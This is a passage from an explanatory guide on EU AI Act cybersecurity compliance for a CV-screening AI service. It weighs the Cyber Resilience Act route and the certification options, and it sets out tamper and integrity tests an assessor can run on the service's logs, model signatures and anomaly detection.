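The CV screener may not qualify for this route. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* defines a product with digital elements as a software or hardware product "and its remote data processing solutions". Employers open the screener in a browser and install nothing, so its remote processing may not belong to any product. A purely hosted service is therefore probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, although the boundary is uncertain where a web page runs a lot of code on the user's computer.

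If the provider added a phone app for recruiters, the app would be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The server functions that the app needs would count as part of the product if the provider had designed them or was responsible for their design. The language model runs on the supplier's servers and might still not be covered. Adding an app just to use Article 42(3) would not be worthwhile, because the provider would take on all the duties of a second law.

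Providers can instead rely on certification under Article 42(2) of the AI Act. A system with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate or statement covers them and once the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The first such scheme, EUCC, covers IT products such as chips and smart cards. It might suit the device that holds the provider's signing keys, but a certificate for that device would not show whether the AI system resists instructions hidden in CVs.

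Many software companies already have a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard is not an EU scheme under Article 42(2), so the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. It is still reasonable evidence of the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

### Tests an assessor can run

The CV-screening provider has no finished standard or suitable certificate to use, so it has to rely largely on its own tests. The assessor could be a colleague who did not build the system, an auditor sent by the employer, or an authority. The tests should run on a separate server with the same release and a copy of the log, because tampering with the live log would destroy evidence. Before the tests start, a witness countersigns a checkpoint of the copy.

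| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a stored record | Changes one score from 58 to 68, rebuilds all later hashes and signs new checkpoints | The witness's software rejects the altered log and accepts an untouched copy |
| Delete the last hour | Removes about 2,100 records that the witness has already covered, then lets the log grow past its old length | The witness refuses the next checkpoint, and an alert reaches a person within ten minutes |
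| Install an unsigned model | Tries three ranking models: one unsigned, one signed by a stranger and one changed after signing | The server refuses all three, keeps the approved release running and logs each attempt |
| Reinstall an old release | Installs last year's release with its genuine signature and old number | The server refuses it, but accepts the same contents under a new number with two approvals |
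| Plant an anomalous session | Exports a whole test vacancy, then tries to send messages before anyone has released the list | The service holds every message, and a person examines the alert within an hour |

For the first test, the assessor gets the test server's signing key, because the test checks whether the log would reveal tampering by the provider itself. The untouched copy shows whether the checking software simply rejects everything.

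The log has to grow in the second test because a faulty witness might compare only lengths, detecting a shortened log but accepting a longer one with different contents. No witness can protect records written since the last checkpoint, so the assessor should also delete some of these and check whether the daily comparison with the mail server's count reveals the missing messages.

The third test uses the provider's small ranking model because the supplier keeps the language model. For the language model, the assessor can change the supplier's version name in the settings file. The server should then not start, because the settings do not match the manifest. The assessor should also add a line to the prompt on the running server. The server passes if the next log record contains the hash of the altered prompt and the service stops sending messages. This second check would have exposed the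 fault in the March 2028 example, where the server logged the expected hash without checking the file.

The fourth test also covers the approved rollback, after which the scores on the test CVs should return to their former values within a time the provider set beforehand, perhaps 30 minutes.

Signature and version checks behave the same way each time, so one success per variant is fairly good evidence. Anomaly detection is less predictable, and a detector that finds only half of all suspicious exports would still pass a single test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 90% of suspicious export sessions, the assessor needs 29 detections in a row, because a detector with a 90% rate would achieve that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The 29 sessions should differ in speed, time of day and number of applications, or they will test little more than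 one rule.

The provider files the dated and signed test results under point 2(g) of Annex IV, together with the hash of the release manifest. It should include failed tests, with the correction and the repeated result. It should also rerun the relevant tests whenever it changes the log, the gateway or the detector.
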